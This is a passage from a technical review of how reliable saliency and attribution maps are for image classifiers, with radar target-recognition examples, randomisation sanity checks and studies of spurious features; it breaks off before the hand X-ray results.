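3. The possible networks include ones that behave in any specified way near the image and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

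Under these assumptions, every rule for reading the scores satisfies

detection rate ≤ false alarm rate

where both rates are for the worst case among the possible networks. Flipping a coin already achieves equality. The proof works like the table: for any behaviour near the image and any score, some network has both, so two networks with opposite behaviour can share a score. The result extends to groups of features, such as all the clutter pixels, and it covers both integrated gradients and Shapley values.

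The theorem's worst case may be rare, because training might produce only networks for which the scores are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of them image datasets, and varied single features by up to 10% of their range to see which ones affected the output. Integrated gradients and Shapley values performed close to chance in almost all the tests. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance.

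The image tests examined single pixels, which seldom matter much on their own, so they are weaker evidence about a whole region such as the clutter. The theorem also concerns small changes to the image. A reviewer who only wants to know what happens when the baseline replaces all the clutter can run the network on the original and altered images, without using a map.

### Asking the network directly

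Bilodeau and colleagues' way out is to choose a specific question and run the network repeatedly to answer it. Suppose a pixel may rise by up to δ, the reviewer cares about output changes of at least ε, and the output never changes by more than L per unit of brightness. Trying n random values of the pixel gives no false alarms and

detection rate = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each try has a 40% chance of exposing the effect, and five tries give a detection rate of 92%. For ten pixels that vary independently, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so searching thousands of independent clutter pixels is infeasible.

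A narrower question takes much less computation to answer. For example, a reviewer can ask whether the T72 score changes when all the clutter gets brighter by the same number of decibels. Only one number varies, so a handful of runs may be enough. The effect of the clutter's texture has to be tested separately.

### Maps that partly copy the image

Guided backpropagation discards negative signals during the backward pass. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analysed the effect in a small convolutional network with random weights. Because such a network has learned nothing, a map of its decision ought to look like noise. The plain gradient map does, but the guided map approaches a copy of the input image as the number of filters grows.

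Guided backpropagation can closely copy a patch of the input image because a filter responds to the patch only if its weights point in roughly the same direction as the patch's pixel values. The method removes negative signals, so it adds the weights of the responding filters with a positive sign. Their differences average out, leaving the patch they have in common. For colour filters of 3 by 3 pixels, about a thousand are enough for a close copy. The plain gradient adds the weights with random signs, so the patch cancels as well.

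Training changes this only partly. The first layers of a trained network respond mainly to edges, so the guided map loses flat areas and keeps outlines, but it stays nearly the same for every class. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda so that it still looked like a panda but the network classified it as a "busby", a fur hat. The plain gradient map changed considerably, while the guided map hardly changed. On a radar crop, a method that partly copies the image will tend to highlight the bright vehicle regardless of which features the network uses.

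Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) has a related defect. It starts from the class score and divides it among the units of each layer in turn, until it reaches the pixels. One popular version passes back only positive contributions, which amounts to multiplying the signal at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) proved that a long product of such matrices generally approaches a matrix that turns every signal into the same pattern.

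Applying a matrix with the rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) at each layer shows how quickly the signals for different classes converge. If the signal for "T72" starts as (1, 0) and the signal for "T62" as (0, 1), they become (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) after one layer. After three layers they are (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504), too close to tell apart on a colour scale. The last layers, which decide between the classes, have almost no influence on the map.

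Sixt and colleagues tested eight kinds of modified backpropagation and found that only DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's value with its value for a reference image, avoided the problem. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative contributions mix, and when they removed the mixing, it failed too. Methods that use the true gradient, or only the network's outputs, do not have this problem.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, extended the copying result to LRP and similar methods under milder assumptions about the random weights. They interpreted the maps more favourably, as showing the input information the network uses rather than scoring pixels. That may help someone studying which details survive the early layers, but the copying theorem also holds for an untrained network, which weakens this interpretation.

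### What a class score contains besides the decision

True gradients do change with the class, but they have a different problem. The formula that turns class scores into probabilities, called softmax, uses only the differences between scores. Scores of 5 for the T72 and 3 for the T62 give probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do scores of 15 and 13. The amount added to both scores can even vary with the image:

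new fᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) + g(x), for every class i

Adding the same function g of the input to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but it adds the gradient of g to the gradient of each score. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) conclude in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that the gradient of a single class score can therefore be arbitrary without any change in the network's predictions. Implementation invariance does not prevent this, because the old and new class scores are different functions.

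In practice, gradient maps are far from arbitrary, and Srinivas and Fleuret suggest why. A class score can also measure how typical an image is of its class. Its gradient would then show what T72 images look like, including the features that T62 images share, rather than what separates the two. In tests on small photographs of 100 kinds of object, training a network to make its scores better measures of typicality also made its gradient maps clearer, and training it the opposite way made them worse. The network with the clearer maps classified less accurately, at 72.2% compared with 78.0% for ordinary training.

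A reviewer can cancel the shared term g by mapping the difference between two class scores, such as T72 minus T62. The term also cancels in the gradient of the training loss. For the same reason, Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that pixel-removal tests record the change in probability or accuracy, not just the class score.

### Offset and gain

Even a network with a single input and a single weight can have two different maps for the same behaviour. Let the weight be 2 and the input 1, so that the output is 2. Now add 3 to the input and correct for it with a bias of −6. The output is 2 × 4 − 6 = 2, as before, but input times gradient has gone from 1 × 2 = 2 to 4 × 2 = 8. Doubling the input and halving the weight also keeps the output at 2, and has a different effect on the maps:

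| Version | Input | Weight | Bias | Output | Gradient | Input times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Offset of 3 | 4 | 2 | −6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Gain of 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The gain is a smaller problem than the offset. A gain that is the same for every pixel rescales the whole gradient map without changing its pattern. An offset adds a multiple of the gradient to the input-times-gradient map, which can change the pattern.

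*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) showed the offset effect with two handwritten-digit networks that had identical weights and predictions. One took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave the same maps for both networks, but input times gradient did not. Integrated gradients also gave different maps when the baseline was all zeros. Using the darkest pixel value as the baseline made the maps match, but this failed when the offset varied from pixel to pixel.

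Pixel values in radar and infrared images depend partly on convention. Infrared cameras convert heat into pixel values using a gain and an offset that differ between cameras, and many cameras readjust both automatically. Individual detector elements can also have their own offsets, which is the case where the darkest-pixel baseline failed. Radar software may store echo amplitude directly or in decibels, and on a decibel scale, doubling the gain adds an offset of about 6 dB. Two suppliers could therefore deliver networks that behave identically on the same scenes but have different attribution maps.

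The baseline has to shift with the data. In the example, a baseline of 0 should become 3 after the offset, and integrated gradients then gives (4 − 3) × 2 = 2, as it did originally. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists this property as an axiom called affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same if the input, the baseline and the network all adjust to the same shift and stretch. Kindermans and colleagues propose normalising the data before it reaches the network, but note that this does not cover every transformation.

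### Noise and retraining

A second pass over the same tank produces different speckle, and gradient maps can change sharply in response to such small differences. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) used adversarial training, which exposes the network to deliberately disturbed images, to reduce this sensitivity. The resulting gradient maps were sparser and more stable under random noise. Also smoothing the network's feature maps improved stability further without lowering performance on a removal-based test of faithfulness. Developers can use this remedy only if they are willing to train a different network.

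Retraining a network can change its attribution map for the same image. Training starts from random weights and uses the images in random order, so each run produces a different network, often with the same accuracy. In MSTAR, both the vehicle and the clutter reveal the class, so one network could rely mostly on the vehicle and another mostly on the clutter.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order, not that scores add up to a total. The core of the argument is that if two equally good networks rank the target and the clutter in opposite orders, any single ranking is wrong about one of the networks.

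Recent measurements of the effect vary widely. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their random choices. On small colour photographs, accuracy within a pool typically varied by less than half a percentage point. They then used plain gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and LRP to compare the highest-scoring pixels for pairs of networks that gave the same answer. They concluded that networks with similar accuracy may still rely on different features.

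*The Explainability Illusion* (2026) reports a starker case for vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. Three training runs on the same data produced three different patterns of explanation, which the paper calls aligned, inverted and unexplainable.

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, found attribution maps to be more stable. They trained networks to predict human ratings of image authenticity, and made maps with Grad-CAM, LIME and a masking method. Repeated runs of one network design usually gave similar maps, but agreement between designs was generally weak even when they predicted equally well. The repeated runs retrained only the last few layers and kept the rest fixed, so the result probably overstates how stable the maps would be for a network trained from scratch.

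The lowest figures for agreement between runs come from data other than images. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examined networks that plan delivery routes and found that the top-ranked stop matched between training runs only about half the time. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) used 13 samples of coral data and found that the features gradients selected in different runs overlapped no more than random choices would.

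Coarser summaries tend to be more stable. In some of the routing networks, the most important family of features was the same between runs 95 to 99% of the time, but in others only about 63%. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) found that correlations computed from region scores were stable across training runs. For a radar network, this is a reason to compare the totals for target, shadow and clutter rather than individual pixels.

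Some of this variation may be legitimate, because a faithful map has to change if a second network relies more on the clutter. A map is therefore evidence about one set of weights, and a reviewer needs new maps after a software update.

### When the developer supplies the map

Developers can deliberately alter a network's attribution maps without changing its predictions. A map supplied with the software is therefore the developer's claim about the network, and a good test score does not confirm it. A reviewer can compute new maps from the delivered weights on images they choose. This rules out maps taken from a different network and a flattering selection of examples, but not a network that was itself altered to change its maps.

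The defences researchers have tested are narrow. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) compared maps computed from class scores with maps computed from probabilities. Altering the network badly distorted the class-score maps but did not change the probability maps. This fits Srinivas and Fleuret's analysis, but using probability maps protects only against alterations that cancel in the probabilities. Normalising the inputs protects against simple offsets. The adversarial training described earlier addresses noise and was not tested against a dishonest developer.

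Direct queries have an advantage here because they use only outputs. An alteration that leaves every output the same cannot change their results.

### Locating adversarial scatterers in radar images

A map can be useful for a narrower job, such as pointing an analyst to tampering with the target. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) studied simulated attacks in which someone attaches small radar reflectors, called scatterers, to a vehicle to make the classifier misidentify it. On MSTAR, one scatterer per image cut the accuracy of three ordinary networks from 97 or 98% to between 38 and 48%, and three scatterers cut it to between 8 and 17%.

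Their defence used Bayesian neural networks, in which each weight is a probability distribution instead of a fixed number. The computer draws a set of weights, classifies the image and repeats this many times. If the classifications vary widely between draws, the network is uncertain and the image is suspect. This check caught 66 to 86% of the attacked images with a false alarm rate of 10%.

Ye and colleagues then made a map of each attacked image to show where the scatterers were. They averaged guided backpropagation maps over the draws, reduced the scores of pixels that varied a lot between draws, and kept only the highest-scoring pixels:

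| Pixels highlighted, out of 7,744 | Share of scatterers caught |
|---|---|
| 10 | 23.5 to 73.6% |
| 50 | 54.9 to 90.7% |
| 100 | 68.9 to 94.4% |

The ranges cover the three network designs and attacks with one, two or three scatterers. Single scatterers were the easiest to catch. Ye and colleagues recommend highlighting at least 50 pixels, which is still less than 1% of the image.

These results are encouraging for an analyst who already has a suspect image, but they are weak evidence that the maps are faithful. Guided backpropagation partly copies its input, and strong scatterers appear as bright spots there. Marking the 50 brightest pixels might therefore catch many of the same scatterers, but the reported results don't include that comparison. The measure also doesn't penalize highlights in the wrong places. With 50 highlighted pixels and at most three scatterers, many highlights may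 fall on ordinary parts of the vehicle, and the analyst would still have to work out which ones matter.

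## Randomisation tests of whether a map depends on the model

When Nie and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to a small network with random weights, the map nearly copied the input image. A tester can make the same comparison on a full-sized network by replacing its learned weights with random numbers and checking whether the map changes. This doesn't require a correct map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of this kind, which researchers now call randomisation tests or sanity checks.

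### Scrambling the weights or shuffling the labels

The weight test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers. The cascading version starts with the output layer and works down, randomising one more layer at each step until no learned weights remain. The independent version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained. After each step, the tester recomputes the map for the same image and compares it with the original. A map that stays the same even when all the weights are random does not depend on what the network learned.

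The label test compares the maps of two networks of the same design, one trained on the true labels and the other on shuffled labels, where a picture of a truck may be labelled "T72". The second network has no real pattern to learn, so it can only memorise its training images. Adebayo and colleagues trained this network to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled training set, but its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing.

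They used four measures of similarity:

- the rank correlation between the pixel scores of the two maps, with plus and minus signs kept
- the same rank correlation with the signs dropped
- structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the mean, variance and covariance of the scores in small windows
- the correlation between histograms of gradients, which record the directions of the edges in each block of 16 by 16 pixels

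Comparisons of real maps with random noise averaged less than 0.005 on every measure, so two unrelated maps produce a value near zero.

The largest network in the main experiments was Inception v3, which sorts photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. Adebayo and colleagues scrambled it in 17 steps. They also tested smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits and clothing.

| Method | Scrambled weights | Shuffled labels |
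|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks up |
| Input times gradient, integrated gradients | Signs change, outline of the object stays | Signs change, outline stays |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some change, but the digit stays highlighted |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that plain gradients and Grad-CAM pass the randomisation tests. Guided backpropagation fails, as does Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. For a network that estimates a child's age from a skeletal X-ray, guided backpropagation gave virtually the same map with trained weights as with completely random ones.

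The result for input times gradient depends on the signs. Take five pixels from an imaginary radar crop:

| Pixel | Brightness | Gradient, trained | Gradient, scrambled | Product, trained | Product, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Dim grass | 1 | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Bright grass | 2 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Hull | 8 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 3.2 | −3.2 |
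| Turret corner | 10 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −5 | −6 |

The rank correlation between the two radar maps is 0 when the signs of the scores are kept, but 1 when they are ignored, because both maps then rank the pixels in the same order. A reviewer whose software colours pixels by the size of the score and ignores its sign would see a bright vehicle in both maps. Results for Inception v3 were similar. The shape of a bird stayed visible after several steps of randomisation, although the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

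### Why an edge detector looks like an explanation

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no training data and does not depend on any classifier, but Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looks strikingly like some attribution maps. The sharpest edges in a photograph tend to be on the object, so the edge detector highlights what a person would expect a good classifier to use.

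Adebayo and colleagues also showed how a network can produce edges without having learned anything. Their example has a single filter, followed by ReLUs and a sum. A one-dimensional version is enough to see the effect. Let the filter have the arbitrary weights −1, 0.5 and 1, and slide it along a row of pixels that drops from bright to dark:

| Pixel value | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
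| Gradient | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In flat areas every ReLU is on, so each pixel's gradient is the sum of the three weights, 0.5. The drop in brightness turns two ReLUs off, and the gradient changes only near them. On a radar crop, brightness changes most sharply around the vehicle and its shadow, so such a map would outline both.

### How the choice of task affects the result

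Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept that a useful map must depend on the network, but object to the images used in the 2018 tests. The handwritten digit images contain only a digit, and ImageNet photographs often show one centred object. A random network may respond to that object too, because the image contains little else. The correct maps for the random and trained networks would then look alike, and a method that produced them would fail the test even though its maps were correct.

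They therefore built tasks in which the two correct maps should differ. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, one from five classes that included espresso and one from five that included baboons. The label depended only on the picture from the espresso group. They trained a network to about 77% accuracy on these pairs and compared its maps with those of a random network. The random network's map highlighted both pictures, while the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, with both plain gradients and guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation also passed on a task of telling whole digits from digits with the bottom half missing.

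These comparisons rest on example maps judged by eye, but they are enough to show that guided backpropagation can depend on training. They don't show that it is safe for target recognition, because the espresso and the baboon both have strong outlines and the method only had to omit one of them. A reviewer needs a method that can highlight faint grass while leaving a bright tank unmarked, which is harder for a method that tends to copy the image.

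The objection applies to MSTAR, where each crop has one bright vehicle in the middle. A random network may well respond mostly to the vehicle, so similar maps before and after scrambling the weights would be weak evidence against an attribution method.

### Noise, and what survives the scrambling

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) begins with two tests that disagree about which attribution methods are better. Guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation did worse than gradient methods when the network's weights were randomised. They did substantially better when the researchers blurred the highest-scoring patches of an image and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Binder and colleagues ran both tests on three networks and averaged the results over 1,000 photographs.

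Part of their explanation is that noise improves a method's result in the weight test. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a window, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Suppose a method produces the same underlying pattern whatever the weights are, and adds fresh noise each time. If the noise has the same variance as the pattern, the factor falls from 1 to about 0.5. With nine times the variance it falls to about 0.1. The method would appear to pass although its pattern never changed. Binder and colleagues proved that completely uncorrelated noise gives close to the lowest possible similarity, and gradient maps are known to be noisy.

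Scrambling from the output downwards also leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no random layers above them can, and a faithful map has to stay blank there. Strong signals from the lower layers tend to remain strong. If one of two equally large groups of units is at least five times as active as the other, then by Binder and colleagues' theorem the weaker group has at most about a 6% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one after random weights are applied. With nine weak units for every strong one, this upper limit rises to about 17%.

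Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one layer of such a network, its class scores remained clearly correlated with the original scores. Since the network still behaved much as before, its map should not have changed much either.

They concluded that the weight randomisation test can show whether randomising the weights changes a method's maps at all, but cannot rank the methods. This removes a common argument for plain gradients, which is that their maps change more than those of other methods. A method still fails the test if its maps stay the same after every layer is randomised.

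### The revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the weight test in two ways. Their smooth version adds noise to the image 50 times and averages the resulting maps before the comparison, much as SmoothGrad does. It also scrambles the network from the input upwards to remove strong signals from trained lower layers.

Their efficient version doesn't compare pixels at all. It sorts the scores of a map into bins and computes the entropy ξ, which is low when most scores fall into a few bins and high when they spread evenly. The result is the relative rise in entropy after every layer becomes random:

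q = (ξ_random − ξ_original) / ξ_original

If a map has 70% of its scores in one of four bins and 10% in each of the others, its entropy is 0.94. If scrambling spreads them evenly, the entropy becomes 1.39 and q is 0.47. This version needs only two maps per image, but it assumes that a random network's map should be more complex, so a map that was already close to random before the scrambling cannot score high.

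The changes altered the rankings. Gradient methods did worse under the smooth test once averaging had removed some of their noise, as Binder and colleagues' analysis predicts. The largest SSIM gap between methods shrank slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Under the efficient test, guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients, the reverse of the 2018 result. No method was best across all the tasks, and random maps did not always rank last.

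Hedström and colleagues also checked whether each test gave steady results under slight disturbances and different results under severe ones, scoring it on a scale where 1 is perfect. Each revised version scored higher than the original in 12 of 16 settings, but often only slightly. The original scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the efficient version between 0.55 and 0.74.

Every method they tried changed to some degree when they randomised the network, so they say all the methods pass the yes/no test. Adebayo and colleagues had reported no change for guided backpropagation. The result evidently depends on how much change counts as passing, and neither paper sets a threshold that a reviewer could adopt.

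### Vision transformers

Several recent papers apply the weight test to a method they introduce. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) scrambled the weights of a small transformer from the top block down and reported that its maps were destroyed. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that scrambling the classification layer reduced correlations with the original map to below 0.5, after which they levelled off. Neither result provides much evidence about the standard methods on the same networks.

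*qZACH-ViT* (2026) compares several methods on a transformer for medical images, and shows that cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps are proportional, can stay high even when a map changes substantially. After full scrambling, integrated gradients changed most by this measure, with a cosine of 0.628. The transformer's built-in map had a cosine of 0.963, even though the order of its patches had partly reversed and its top 10% of patches overlapped with the original top 10% by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

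This happens because cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. The maps (1.1, 1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1, 1.1) rank three patches in opposite orders, but their cosine similarity is 0.987. Two other methods, one based on attention and one that hides random parts of the image, also had cosine similarities near 1, although their rankings got worse too.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the calculations behind the maps. It treats the backward pass as a set of weighted paths through the network and measures the distance between the paths before and after scrambling. This distance can distinguish a trained network from a scrambled one even when their maps look alike. This helps someone developing a method, but a reviewer who has only the map cannot see the difference.

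A related check shuffles the pixels of the image and leaves the network unchanged. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) used both this check and layer scrambling on photographs of pets. An edge detector's output would also change if the pixels were shuffled, so this check cannot show that a map depends on the network.

### Object detectors

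Many targeting aids are detectors, which search a whole scene and draw boxes around objects, so results for classifiers may not apply to them. A detector outputs a class and a set of coordinates for each box, and the class and each coordinate can have their own map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) ran the tests on three detectors trained on everyday photographs, using guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad.

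For the weight test they scored 15 detections by eye on six criteria. A combination lost a point if, for example, the scrambled detector's map still highlighted only the object in the box or looked like the output of an edge detector. It gained a point if the map's texture changed. Higher totals mean that the map depends more on the weights:

| Detector | Guided backpropagation, with or without SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients, with or without SmoothGrad |
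|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues infer that the detector matters more than the attribution method. However, EfficientDet-D0 contains no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation reduces to the plain gradient, and the top score there is not evidence for guided backpropagation. On Faster R-CNN, the guided backpropagation maps of the scrambled network showed a checkerboard pattern, which raised their SSIM.

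The paper is inconsistent about which combinations of method and detector pass. It reports in the results section that all the methods pass, but concludes that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests and that the SSD maps are insensitive to the weights. Because the results come from 15 detections scored by eye, the safest reading is that a method can do well on one detector and badly on another.

The label test used sonar images of marine debris, such as chains and drink cartons. Sonar images are closer to radar images than photographs are, because sonar and radar both record echoes. Padmanabhan and colleagues trained one SSD detector on true labels and another on random labels with disturbed bounding boxes. They judged that all the methods passed, but for several detections the two detectors' maps differed only in strength and texture. Their software rescaled each map before displaying it,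 which removes differences in strength.

### What a pass or a fail means

A randomisation test compares E(M, x), the map for image x and network M, with E(M′, x), the map for the same image and the scrambled network M′. The reviewer instead needs to distinguish a network that relies on the target from one that relies on the clutter.

A pass shows only that the map depends on the weights, or on the labels in the label test. A program that coloured the image using random numbers seeded by the network's weights would pass, because its map would change completely when the weights changed, but the map would contain no information about grass or tanks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore calls the tests necessary but not sufficient.

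A fail disqualifies a method for the reviewer's purpose if the test is sound. That requires three things:

- The scrambled network must really use different parts of the image, which Yona and Greenfeld showed is not guaranteed.
- The similarity measure must not be dominated by something irrelevant, such as a checkerboard or the brightness of the input.
- Enough of the network must change, since scrambling only the top layers leaves much of its behaviour intact.

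If the maps still match under these conditions, the method gives the same map for networks that use different evidence, so a reviewer can't tell from the map which network it is meant to explain. The map may still be correct for one of them. For example, a program that always highlights the vehicle gives a correct map for classifiers that rely on the vehicle, but it gives the same map for classifiers that rely on the grass.

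The most relevant M′ would therefore be a network known to rely on the clutter, as in experiments that plant a spurious feature. Scrambling takes less work and can eliminate an unsuitable method before anyone trains such a network.

### Radar, infrared and aerial networks

None of the studies above applied the tests to a network that recognises military targets in radar, infrared or aerial images. The sonar experiment comes closest in how its images are formed. Bauer and colleagues used radar images, but they compared maps for different classes without changing the network's weights, which tests only whether a map depends on the class.

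The nearest aerial evidence is about land cover. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) studied five attribution methods on three sets of airborne and satellite scenes, with labels such as farmland and urban land. They found randomisation measures more stable than measures based on removing pixels or on localisation. Their scenes have no background, because every part of the image belongs to some class. A military crop has a small target on a large background, so the localisation problems they describe may be milder there, but their results don't show which attribution methods would pass a randomisation test on such crops.

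The weight test would take little computing on MSTAR, because the crops are small and the scrambled networks need no training. The label test requires training only one new network. Speckle could make gradient maps noisier and lower their SSIM for the reason Binder and colleagues give. A tester would therefore do better to compare signed totals for the target, shadow and clutter over several random draws of the weights.

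## Experiments and cases in which maps were used to find spurious features

Researchers can train a network to rely on a spurious feature by planting it in the training images, instead of scrambling the network's weights. In a few cases they have also found a spurious feature that nobody planted.

### The husky and the wolf

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light area at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

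"Why Should I Trust You?" describes an experiment in which 27 graduate students, all of whom had taken a graduate course in machine learning, saw ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. Eight predictions were right, and the two errors were on photographs of a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same photographs with LIME maps and answered the same questions.

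| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change in the direction a reviewer would hope for. But the trial had no control group that looked at the photographs twice without maps, so some of the change may come from the second look. Nearly half the students had already thought of snow before they saw the maps, probably helped by the two errors. The trial also didn't include a good classifier, and the students might have rejected that one too if its maps had highlighted some snow.

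Another trial in the same paper did include a better classifier, although it used text. The first classifier sorted messages about Christianity and atheism partly by author names and header lines, and scored 94.0% on the standard test. A second, trained without many of these clues, scored 88.6% on that test but 69.0% on new websites, where the first scored 57.3%. People recruited online compared explanations of the two classifiers side by side and were good at picking the better one, whereas choosing by test score would have led to the worse one. Few reviewers have two such classifiers to compare, and an author's name is easier to recognise as irrelevant than a patch of radar clutter.

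### The source tag on the horse pictures

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to find a spurious feature that nobody had planted. The paper examined a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of program that summarises the statistics of small image patches. The classifier recognised horses well on a standard set of 9,963 photographs, but for some horse pictures its LRP map was brightest in the lower left corner, over a line of text giving the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and researchers had used the dataset for years without noticing.

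Lapuschkin and colleagues then checked the finding without maps. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures made the classifier much less confident, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed its prediction from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly affected the output of a neural network trained for the same task, and that network's map highlighted the horse and rider.

Since it takes a long time to look through thousands of maps, they also developed a method called spectral relevance analysis, which sorts the maps into groups:

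1. Compute an LRP map for each image of the class under review.
2. Shrink the maps to one small size, which speeds up the comparison.
3. Group similar maps by spectral clustering. This treats each map as a point and links the points, with stronger links between more similar maps.
4. Use the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links to find out how many well-separated groups there are.
5. Look at the groups, if necessary with a plot that places similar maps close together.

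To illustrate the fourth step, suppose three maps highlight the horse and three highlight the corner. Links have a strength of 1 within each trio and 0.05 between the trios. The graph Laplacian, a common matrix for such links, then has the eigenvalues 0, 0.3 and 3.15, the last occurring four times. The two small eigenvalues before the large jump indicate two groups.

For the horse pictures, the method found four groups of maps. One highlighted a horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two highlighted the source tag, one in portrait pictures and the other in landscape pictures.

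The method also showed that the neural network had learned to use padding to recognise aeroplanes. Software had padded the photographs to make them square, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed the problem earlier, when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand.

Clustering can therefore help find a feature that nobody suspects, as long as the network uses it for some images of a class and not for others. The source tag stood out because four fifths of the horse pictures didn't have one. In MSTAR, if a network used the clutter in every image of the ZIL131 truck, all the maps might fall into one group and nothing would stand out. The groups might also reflect which way the truck was facing, because that changes the pattern of bright points.

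### Planted tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether maps reveal a feature that nobody suspects. Their 2022 study used X-rays of hands, which a network sorted into five age groups, X-rays of knees, which it sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted one of three features in the training images of a single class:

- a small hospital tag
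- a pattern of vertical stripes
- a blur applied to the background

To check that a network had really learned to use the feature, they defined a spurious score. It takes images that lack the feature and that the network does not assign to the chosen class j, adds the feature, and records how often the answer becomes j:

spurious score = P(answer with the feature added is j, given that the answer without it is not j)

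If pasting the tag onto 200 such X-rays changes 180 answers to j, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85 for at least one of the features, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every feature and class. Below, spurious networks are called "faulty" and normal ones "sound".

They made maps with plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, and compared them using structural similarity (SSIM). By their rule of thumb, values of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate similarity and more than 0.75 high similarity. There were three measures:

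- **Known feature.** This compares a faulty network's map for an image with the feature to an ideal map that highlights only the feature. A high value is good.
- **Unknown feature.** This compares the maps of a faulty and a sound network for an image without the feature. A high value is bad, because someone who sees only such images has little chance of noticing the fault.
- **False alarm.** This compares the maps of a sound and a faulty network for an image with the feature. A second version compares the sound network's map with the ideal map. A high value is bad in both versions.

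The results for the hand X-rays were:

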